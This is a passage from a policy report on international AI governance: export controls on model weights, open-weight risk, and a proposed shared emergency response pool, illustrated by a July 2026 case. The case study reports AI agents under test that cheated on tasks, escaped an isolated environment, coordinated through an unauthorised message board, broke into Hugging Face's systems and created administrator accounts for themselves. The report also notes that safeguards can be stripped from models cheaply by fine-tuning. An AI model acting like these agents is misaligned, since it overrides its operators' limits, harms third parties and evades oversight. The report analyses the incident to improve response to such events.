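Governments have slightly more experience restricting transfers of weights than recording who holds them. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later training. It exempted published weights and closed models that had used less training compute than the most powerful published model. BIS,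 Commerce's export-control bureau, did not think any existing model met the criteria.

The rule's status then remained unclear for well over a year. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not repeal it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the original rule was still legally in effect.

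In June 2026 Commerce instead sent the letter that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, even through Anthropic's own servers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The legal basis is doubtful, because BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

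The 2025 export control on model weights ended on 19 November 2026, when a new rule on chips took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule formally removes the export category for weights and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also removes the provision that extended the control to weights trained abroad with American technology. The United States therefore has no general export control designed for weights. It still restricts the chips, and it may send another company a letter like Anthropic's if the courts allow it.

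China, by contrast, proposed on 16 October 2026 to add 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft covers the weights and source code of models above certain performance thresholds. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, gives the thresholds as 10²⁶ FLOP, two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten. The Straits Times describes a narrower rule, which covers these models only if they were also trained on data that China considers important to national security or the economy. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

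One part of the announcement applied immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that, until the revised list takes effect, exporters must register any transfer of the listed technologies beforehand, including transfers already under way. Registration applies when a Chinese company sells or licenses the technology abroad or comes under foreign control. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the list and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license.

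This is the closest thing to an international register of weights, but it records only transfers out of one country, and only that country's government sees the records. The threshold may be more useful to a founding conference, because China's draft, the cancelled American control and California's law all use 10²⁶ operations, so delegates would have a number to start from.

### Models that anyone can download

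China's draft, like the American control, largely exempts open-weight models. It doesn't cover technology already in the public domain, and the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development, so exports can go ahead once the company has registered them. A similar exemption makes sense for a holdings register, because anyone may have a copy of weights that a developer has published, and a list of holders would serve no purpose.

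Open models are also close behind the best closed ones. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* gives two 2026 estimates from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May the centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it judged GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If that gap persists, guarding a closed model's weights gives the world roughly six to eight months before people can download something about as capable. That is long enough to repair a lot of vulnerable software, but a register that tracked the same weights for ten years would spend most of that time tracking a model no more capable than ones anyone could download. Both estimates are of overall ability, and the gap could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous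 skill.

Reporting an open model is useful before its release. A developer could notify the secretariat a few weeks ahead, giving the model's fingerprint, size and test results. The tests should include a version with its safeguards deliberately removed, because users will remove them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that training on a few dozen examples can remove safeguards in minutes. If the results were alarming, other governments would have time to warn hospitals and banks or ask the developer to delay the release, though the developer could refuse if the rules required only reporting.

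The case for going beyond reporting and restricting release is that developers can't recall weights once they are released. The developer of a closed model can block a malicious customer or correct a fault for everyone, but it can't do either for copies that others have downloaded. China's commerce ministry warns, in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, that non-state groups could use AI that writes and modifies malicious code to attack critical infrastructure.

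Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access can make people less safe. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. Most countries can't train an advanced model, so downloading one is their main way to have AI that a foreign company or government doesn't control. If the downloads stop, he expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and unsupervised suppliers. The Anthropic shutdown showed this dependence, and at the G7 summit that month President Macron complained that the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight.

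Some of Gomes's evidence is weaker than his argument. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not that the evasion caused more harm than open access would have. His point about safeguards is stronger, because researchers removed the protections from a closed OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents, using the company's own customization service. However, OpenAI could change or withdraw that service. Restriction is therefore easiest to justify for a model with new and dangerous abilities, and hard to justify for one no more capable than what people can already download.

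Gomes would move the controls to hardware, with chips that can confirm what they are running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until then, governments could require large data centres to report who is using their chips. The new American rule requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, enough to run about 54 copies of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model. A reporting duty at that level could reveal someone running many AI agents, but it would miss someone running a single copy, and many smaller models can run without a data centre.

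## The case for a shared emergency capacity

Even complete records of chips, training runs and weights would not stop an AI system that was doing damage. Stopping it would take people and equipment, which an emergency pool would supply. Because members would share the pool, each could call on more help than it could afford to maintain alone.

The EU already has a pool of this kind for cyberattacks, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has an emergency fund for disease outbreaks. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's servers, which provides a case to test the idea on.

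### Why reports are not enough

After a declaration or a theft report, someone must still find the machines running the model and disconnect them, and many governments have few people who can do this. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for advanced AI risks by the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and emergency response was among the clearest gaps. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed secret preparations, but secret teams would be of little use to other countries.

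The other argument for a pool concerns timing. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that binding international coordination on AI is close to impossible now. The United States sees no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights. International bodies have no enforcement power, companies far outspend regulators, and governments disagree about basic facts.

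The paper argues that a crisis could change this for a while, because doing nothing has worse consequences and the people who usually block agreements lose influence. From the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic, it concludes that governments do best in a crisis when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring. In environmental law, for example, American-led negotiators had a draft agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, years before governments were ready to agree to it. When the politics shifted in 2016, the draft became the Kigali Amendment fairly quickly.

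These examples support preparing for a crisis more strongly than they support expecting one to produce an agreement. Three large crises can't show how often crises produce no agreement, and Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises don't reliably produce good rules. They also focus mostly on the rules made after a crisis, whereas a shared pool has to work during one.

Events since March 2026 only partly fit the argument. The September appeal to UN members and the Paris Declaration both followed the July attack, but neither did more about new institutions than propose exploring them. A finished draft might have got further. The attack may also have done too little damage to change anyone's mind.

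### What members would pool

| Resource | Use in an emergency | What members would commit beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Technical responders | Trace the AI system, advise the owners of affected machines, help with repairs | Named experts whose employers will release them at short notice |
| Compute | Run defensive software, study a captured copy of the model | Reserved chips, or a right to take over commercial ones |
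| Defensive AI models | Read logs, find the flaws that the attacker used, write repairs | Accounts for vetted responders, and a model on the pool's own machines |
| Forensic tools | Preserve evidence and compare it across countries | Shared log formats and secure storage |
| Money | Pay for contractors and chips before anyone settles who is liable | Annual contributions |
| Legal permission | Examine a network, isolate a server, suspend an account | Laws and contracts that state who may order what |

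Most of the experts already work at AI companies, security firms or government institutes. In the recommendations that accompany the March paper, Chatham House proposes starting with rapid-response teams drawn from the AI safety and security institutes of allied countries. Those institutes already test models together, and some have agreements with the leading developers.

Legal permission costs the least and probably takes the longest to arrange. An engineer who enters a foreign company's servers uninvited may be committing a crime, even when trying to help, and a cloud provider that disconnects a customer may be breaking a contract. Each member would need a law that protects providers acting on valid orders and sets out who pays if an order was a mistake. Chatham House wants governments to prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically when defined conditions occur. These would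 let officials demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, under judicial limits and strict transparency rules.

### From alarm to public account

In the earlier example of an AI agent spreading through hospital computers in several countries, staff at one hospital notice machines contacting unfamiliar servers, and the national cybersecurity authority alerts the pool's duty officer. Companies and hospitals should also be able to call the officer directly at any hour, because attackers often strike on weekends.

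Next, the duty officer and a few on-call experts triage the alarm by checking whether the problem crosses borders, whether it is still spreading and whether the national teams can cope. They may not know yet whether an AI system is responsible, let alone whose it is, so activation should depend on the harm and how fast it is spreading. Most alarms would end at this stage.

Somebody has to decide to activate the shared emergency pool. A vote of all the members would take too long and let a single member block activation. A better rule would allow the head of the secretariat to send experts and spend a small sum immediately, while leaving any decision to shut down a computer to the state where it is located.

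That state would need a deadline. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a useful one that the company adopted for its own staff after July. Teams called out for a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An international body could not act that fast, but it could also require a temporary pause when doubt remains unresolved.

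Suppose the responders trace the agent to rented servers in another member country. The pool sends the same request to that government and to the cloud provider, listing the machines, the evidence and the action it wants. The provider should copy the disks and cut the network connection but leave the machines running, because switching them off would erase their memory. The government orders the provider to act, under its own law. If the servers are in a country outside the agreement, the pool can only ask for cooperation.

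To contain the agent, the providers have to disconnect every known machine at about the same time, or the agent may move from one to another. If the agent depends on a closed model, the developer can suspend the account it is using. Otherwise the team must clear the machines one by one.

Recovery takes longer. Hospitals rebuild their systems from backups, replace passwords and reconnect the most urgent services first, while the reserved chips scan other hospitals' software for the same flaw. The pool pays the early bills and later tries to get the money back from whoever was responsible.

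The last step is to publish, by a fixed date, an account of what happened and who decided what. People who took no part in the response should write it, since the pool itself may have made some of the mistakes.

### Idle chips or borrowed ones

The most expensive item would be compute, if members insisted on keeping it idle. Reserving 10,000 chips for a year means paying for:

10,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 87.6 million chip-hours

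At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $175 million. Each extra dollar per chip-hour would add $87.6 million. For comparison, Wilkinson and colleagues report that Britain committed £100 million over two years when it announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023.

The alternative is a right to requisition commercial chips when an emergency begins. Suppose cloud providers agree to hand over 10,000 chips within a few hours, at double the normal price, or $4 per chip-hour. A two-week emergency would use 3.36 million chip-hours and cost about $13 million. Three such emergencies in a year would cost about $40 million. Reserving the chips permanently at the normal price would be cheaper only if emergencies filled more than half the year.

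This leaves out any standing fee to the providers and the cost to customers whose work stops. Cloud companies already offer lower prices to customers who accept interruptions, and providers could limit the disruption by taking chips from those customers first. Governments also own suitable machines, such as the German supercomputer Jupiter, which has 24,000 GPUs, and most scientific calculations can wait a fortnight.

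More seriously, borrowed chips may be unavailable when they are needed. The provider could itself be the victim of the emergency, or its government could keep the chips for domestic use. Even a willing provider would need time to clear machines and install the right software.

A small permanent reserve would cover the first hours. At $2 per chip per hour, 500 chips would cost about $8.8 million a year and could run about 35 copies of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. The pool could then get more chips from at least two providers in different countries. Keeping all 10,000 chips idle would make sense only if members expected to have to search the software of thousands of hospitals or banks with no warning.

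### How this differs from building AI together

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, several of them at Oxford, propose a plan with confusingly similar vocabulary. Mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", would pool their compute, researchers and data to train frontier models. They estimate that in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100s, China 231,000, and the other G7 countries 79,000 combined. They argue that countries that cannot build their own models must either depend on the United States and China or fall behind them.

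The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading cluster $20.6 billion, which is a different order of cost from an emergency pool. Sharing makes sense for training because a model costs the same to train however many countries use it, and the chips would always be busy. Sharing an emergency pool makes sense instead because members rarely need it, and seldom at the same time. An attack on software that everyone uses would make many members need it at once, so the founding agreement would need to set the order in which they get help.

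The two plans could still support each other. A joint laboratory could interrupt its training to lend chips in an emergency, and no foreign company could withdraw the laboratory's model. But the blueprint aims to minimise reliance on foreign-owned compute, whereas an emergency team needs good relations with whichever foreign cloud company owns the affected servers. Founders who want an emergency pool soon should keep it separate from the much more expensive laboratory.

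### Pools that already exist

The nearest existing arrangement is the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, created by the EU's Cyber Solidarity Act. Its responders work for private security companies under contract to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. By June 2026 there were 47, according to Poireault's *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks* (2026). Digital Watch's *ENISA takes charge of new EU Cybersecurity Reserve operations* gives the budget as €36 million over three years. That is €12 million a year, or about €255,000 per company if divided equally.

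ENISA assesses requests for help from national crisis authorities and computer emergency teams. According to its *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, members can convert services they have paid for but not used into help with prevention. An AI pool could similarly use its chips to look for flaws in hospital software during quiet months, and stop that work when an emergency arises.

The Reserve also serves some countries outside the EU, including Moldova and Ukraine. Ukraine gained the right to call on it in June 2026, after the Council of the EU approved its inclusion (European Commission, *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks*, 2026). An AI pool could similarly protect countries that contribute little, which matters if an attack could spread from them to other countries.

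The Reserve's performance is harder to judge, because figures for real activations are scarce and the best-documented use is an exercise. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* describes how simulated attacks halted ports and cross-border trains, and participants had to follow ENISA's procedure for requesting the Reserve, which this exercise series had not tested before. So there is decent evidence that governments will pay for a shared team and agree on how to request it, but not yet that the team arrives in time.

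The WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies pools only money. The WHO set it up in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, with a target of $100 million. It can release a first payment within 24 hours, so health workers can start before donors have answered an appeal. The WHO has drawn on it repeatedly, including for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. The fund relies on voluntary contributions, so it depends on donors to refill it after each large outbreak. An AI pool would avoid that problem if its members reliably paid fixed annual dues.

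### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while being tested on how well they could exploit software flaws. This was a control incident, meaning the agents broke the limits on their task without anyone directing them to. An emergency pool probably would not have prevented the incident, but it might have shortened it.

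OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and on 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing, apparently because the people handling the outage didn't know what the other team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. A pool could not have helped at this stage because nobody outside OpenAI knew about these events, so a duty to report near misses would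 have been more useful.

**11–13 July.** The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on a Saturday, using leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws. They went from initial access to administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the agents and rebuilt the affected machines. A pool could have helped only if the company had called it, and most of the damage would have been done before a team joined.

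A shared pool could have been more useful with the analysis. Hugging Face wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A hospital in the same position might not have had the chips or staff to do that, and a pool could have given it a working model the first time it asked.

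On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the same day to ask whether it had been affected. A pool could have made the most difference at this point. It could have sent the major developers and cloud providers a list of the stolen credentials, converted into fingerprints so that the list didn't reveal them, and asked them all to search their records within a day.

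That search might have worked, because OpenAI eventually discovered the connection in much the same way. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found during its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them after the attack.

Finding the match on 17 July would have mattered because the agents were still active inside OpenAI's network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. But the search would have succeeded only if OpenAI had included the records of its own tests, and it evidently did not yet suspect those tests.

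A security alert went off at OpenAI just after noon UTC on 19 July. Nearly five hours later, an agent was still able to create an administrator account for itself. Only OpenAI's own staff could have acted quickly enough to prevent that.

Once OpenAI had made the connection on 20 July, a pool could have asked it to preserve evidence and helped check that the model was no longer running anywhere. OpenAI's technical report says staff reported all work with that family of models shut down by 23 July, but the company found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Outsiders with a list of running jobs might have found it sooner. They could also have warned other victims. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 28 July that the agents had used accounts on four more services.

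The public accounts appeared on 26 August, more than five weeks after the attribution. OpenAI published 37 pages, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published 91 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

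OpenAI agreed to this investigation voluntarily, but it covered little beyond 7–13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same title, lists the questions it left out, including how well the safeguards worked, how far the breach extended and whether the planned repairs were adequate. The public has mainly OpenAI's word on those questions. A pool's founding agreement could let investigators examine the whole period from May to the end of July and give them access to both companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has similarly called on AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or at least review the most serious.

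### Objections

Sceptics' best argument is that an international team is too slow for software. In the July timeline, thirteen hours was hardly enough time to convene a meeting. But a pool would be the second line of defence, behind automatic monitoring and the company's own staff. Incidents can also last much longer than the first break-in. OpenAI's agents were intermittently active somewhere they shouldn't have been from May until 19 July. Advance permissions would save some of the time governments otherwise spend finding the right official and the right law. However, if an agent could copy itself around the world in minutes, a pool would mostly help with the cleanup.

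A pool might also make companies and governments careless. A company could spend less on containing its models if it expected an international team to deal with any escape, and a government could neglect its own cybersecurity staff. To discourage this, members could charge the responsible company for the whole response and publish what it did wrong. They could also require each government to keep a minimum national team and lend people from it to the pool. Charging and publicity would not help when nobody can establish who was responsible, and the members would then have to share the bill.

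The defensive models are a harder problem, because a model that can find flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit. Named responders could use them only during the emergency and only on the pool's machines, with another member reviewing the logs. Sharing an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 adds little danger, since anyone can already download it. The most capable closed models are riskier to share, so their developers should keep the weights and unlock access for approved accounts.

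That access could fail at a bad moment. The developer might be the source of the incident, or its government might cut off foreigners, as Washington did with Anthropic's models in June. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, and a pool should do the same even if that model is weaker. A member's intelligence service might still learn of an unrepaired flaw through the joint work and use it. Starting among allies, as Chatham House suggests, would reduce that risk but would leave out some of the countries where help may be needed.

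Finally, the pool can leave the host government in command. Governments will not let foreigners command operations on their territory, so a pool that required it would attract few members. In the hospital example, the host government gives every order, and the foreign experts supply evidence and advice. Members would consent in advance to a short list of actions, such as isolating a server for 48 hours, and could refuse a request if they gave a reason by a deadline. A state running the harmful system on purpose would refuse, and one embarrassed by it might too.

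American consent matters most because most of the compute is in the United States. A pool without the United States would have had no right to send anyone to OpenAI in July.

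## Which governments and companies favour each design

No government or large AI company has endorsed either design in full. Many want developers to report serious incidents, which would be one part of a reporting regime, but support for joint emergency response is rarer and vaguer. The best evidence comes from a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, where governments and the heads of three AI companies said what they wanted. Speeches don't commit anyone to act, so it also matters what each speaker would gain or lose under each design.

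### The Security Council meeting

The Council first discussed AI in 2023. The September meeting was its first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. It argued that AI was a matter for the Council because AI makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to get, including for people who intend harm.

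Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the four invited speakers, and Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) covers most of the governments. The table also includes a speech quoted in The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) and a call for licensing reported in Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). A dash means these accounts mention no request.

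| Speaker | Rules, tests and reports | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Kratsios, United States | Countries share best practices and regulate at home | – |
| Fu Cong, China | Better regulatory frameworks | Better emergency response and cross-border cooperation |
| Jean-Noël Barrot, France | Common rules made within the UN | – |
| Ed Miliband, Britain | Transparency from AI companies | More capacity to guard against AI accidents |
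| Russia's deputy ambassador | Controls that each state sets for itself | – |
| Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, DR Congo | A part for developing countries in writing the standards | – |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Standards for measuring abilities and risks; fast, accurate incident reports | Secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities and threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Common tests, ways to verify commitments, notice of globally significant incidents | – |
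| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger disclosure of incidents, including full records of what agents did | Wider use of open-source AI |
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, licensing of frontier AI | – |

All four invited speakers wanted better incident reporting, but in these accounts nobody asked states to declare training runs or list who holds model weights, or offered people, chips or money for a shared response. An incident report comes after the event, so it can't give a rival the early warning that Daley wants from declarations.

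UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for somewhat more when he spoke to the Council on 24 November. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and eventually a multilateral framework with independent oversight. These proposals would fit a reporting regime, but the article doesn't mention an emergency pool.

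### The United States

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that it should share best practices so that countries could build their own expertise. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. At home, he said, Washington had worked with developers on testing, set up clearinghouses to coordinate repairs to security flaws, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

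Neither design needs the "global regulator" that Kratsios rejected. A reporting regime can leave every decision about a training run to the country where it takes place, and an emergency pool can leave every order to the host government. But dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes him opposing "new global governance structures" in general, which would probably include a secretariat that receives compulsory declarations. He might object less to a voluntary roster of experts, which is closer to ordinary help between governments.

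The United States also has reason to resist reporting because, as the leader, it has the most to reveal. If both countries declared everything, the United States would disclose nearly five chips for every Chinese chip it learned about, according to Abecassis and colleagues' estimate for October 2025. The exchange may be even less equal because followers can learn from a leader's declarations how large a training run to attempt and how much data to use, while the leader mostly learns about things it has already done.

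In return, the leading country would get some assurance that nobody was catching up in secret. That assurance is worth more when the lead is small. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", so he presumably sees little need for it. American officials who thought the gap was closing would have more reason to sign.

A shared emergency pool would require less of American companies between emergencies than mandatory reporting would. But the United States would supply many of the pool's engineers, chips and models, and could often handle its own emergencies without it. It might prefer to help other countries case by case, which would also let it choose whom to help and on what terms. Washington already uses access to chips as leverage in this way.

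The White House has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It could improve safety inside those companies, but a foreign government would still learn only what they or Washington chose to share.

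### China and its channel with Washington

The Chinese text of Fu Cong's call for emergency response mechanisms does not clearly support a pool. In Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he asks for continued improvement of regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, then turns to misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. He names no shared team, fund or reserve. Each country could do what he asked by improving its own services and exchanging contact details with the others.

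Fu was more specific about access to technology, saying that countries had the right to choose their own AI products. He also objected to exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Those demands fit China's position, since it is a large supplier of open-weight models and faces American limits on chips.

A pool open to every country would suit China fairly well, because China could supply useful models and win goodwill. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model in July, according to The Indian Express. A pool limited to American allies would be one of the small circles that Fu complained about.

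Reporting is a harder choice for China. China would learn about more compute than it disclosed, but a chip register could show the US government how many restricted American chips Chinese companies had obtained and where they were. China might therefore accept declarations of large training runs more readily than a register of chips. Either would be easier for it to accept than inspectors with access to weights, which Wilkinson and colleagues think China would refuse.

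China is also promoting its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Fu described it as the first intergovernmental body for AI and invited more countries to join. Its planned work on standards and open-source AI does not require compulsory declarations or response teams. Members could add an emergency service later, and China would have a lot of influence over it as the host. But as long as the United States stayed out, the service would have no agreed way to access machines in American data centres.

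The United States and China have arranged to tell each other about some AI incidents. Before Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, the two governments had discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the visit produced an incident channel and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

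The channel is closer to reporting than to a pool, since one government can notify the other without offering any help. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese ministry, a quick message might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack, though Beijing would have to trust Washington. Because the two governments can get this benefit without including anyone else, they may be less interested in a wider regime.

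### Britain, France and the EU

France has argued more openly for international rules than any other permanent member of the Security Council. Barrot said that AI should not advance faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control it. The day before, President Macron told the General Assembly that he wanted governments to be able to audit models themselves and every region to have its own computing power and language models. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he also intends France to take part in the race to build frontier AI.

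These aims are compatible while French companies are small. A regime with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would require American companies to report long before it affected Mistral, but France would have more to lose if Mistral caught up with them.

Britain is interested in both designs. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that Miliband, the foreign secretary, said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies and that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, which makes it a useful place to raise either design. Britain would contribute experts from its AI Security Institute to a pool and gain access to more chips than it has, so a pool should appeal to it even if mandatory reporting proves impossible.

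The EU has less reason than most governments to oppose either design, because it already has the AI Act's notification duty and the Cybersecurity Reserve. An international reporting duty would extend to foreign developers the obligations that developers selling in Europe already have. The EU would still have to decide whether to share the Commission's confidential files with a secretariat, and whether its Reserve should help countries much further away.

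### Middle powers and poorer states

Most middle powers would give up little under a reporting regime, because they have few large training runs to declare, and they would be warned of other countries' runs. They also have reason to want incident reports. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and accessed non-public files. The Center on International Cooperation identifies the target as a health statistics database. Australia has no frontier developer to protect and may well need help when someone else's agent causes damage, so it would benefit from both designs.

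Canada has suggested a technology stability board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators monitor risks to the financial system and agree on non-binding standards. Governments could set up a similar board to collect reports on AI without first negotiating a treaty. The board would have trouble making anyone file those reports, and it would need separate funds and staff to act in an emergency.

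Poorer states mostly asked for influence and access. Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, said developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in writing. These countries also have economic reasons to worry about strict controls. The Straits Times cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade under the right conditions. Rules that kept models away from the region would put that growth at risk.

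A shared emergency pool would help these countries more directly than declarations, which they have few specialists to read. They would want help without having to pay large dues, and perhaps use of the reserved chips when there is no emergency.

### Who would pay for a pool

Paying for the pool is difficult because it is partly a public good, meaning that countries benefit from it whether or not they contribute. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an AI emergency that causes $200 billion of damage, and that a pool would reduce the expected loss by a tenth. The annual benefit would be:

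5% × $200 billion × 10% = $1 billion

If the pool costs $0.5 billion a year, the world should build it. But a state with a fifth of the exposure gains only $0.2 billion a year, so it will not pay for the pool alone. If five such states split the cost, each would pay $0.1 billion a year and come out $0.1 billion ahead.

Each state would do better still if the others paid. If one stays out, the remaining four pay $0.125 billion each, and the state outside gets its $0.2 billion of protection free. Three states could also afford the pool, at about $0.167 billion each. But if a third state leaves, the last two would have to pay $0.25 billion each, which is more than they gain, so the pool closes.

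The founders could make the agreement take effect only when all five states have joined, so that a state that refuses would lose its own protection. This works if the other four would abandon the plan, but a government that expects them to go ahead anyway can still wait to join.

The pool could also refuse to help countries that don't pay. If half the benefit came from direct help and half from stopping attacks before they spread, a country that didn't pay would still get the second half, worth $0.1 billion. A member would gain $0.2 billion and pay $0.1 billion, so it would be no better off than a non-member. Refusing help would therefore persuade countries to join only if direct help made up more than half of the benefit.

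Nobody knows whether a pool could prevent a tenth of the damage. A pool costing $0.5 billion a year would have to prevent at least 5% of the expected loss to be worth the money, even for all five states together. A pool costing $50 million a year is easier to justify, because one state with a fifth of the exposure could sensibly fund it alone if the pool prevented at least 2.5% of the loss. That is a good reason to begin with a roster of experts and a few hundred chips.

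Reporting suffers less from this problem because a secretariat can withhold its files from countries that don't report. Its main drawback is that the states and companies with the most to declare would have to give up secrets. A conference might therefore find it easier to recruit governments to pay for a pool than to disclose their largest training runs, especially if the pool starts small.

### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to

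The Paris Declaration of 9 November, signed by a group of governments and companies, uses its firmest language on testing. According to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods and results.

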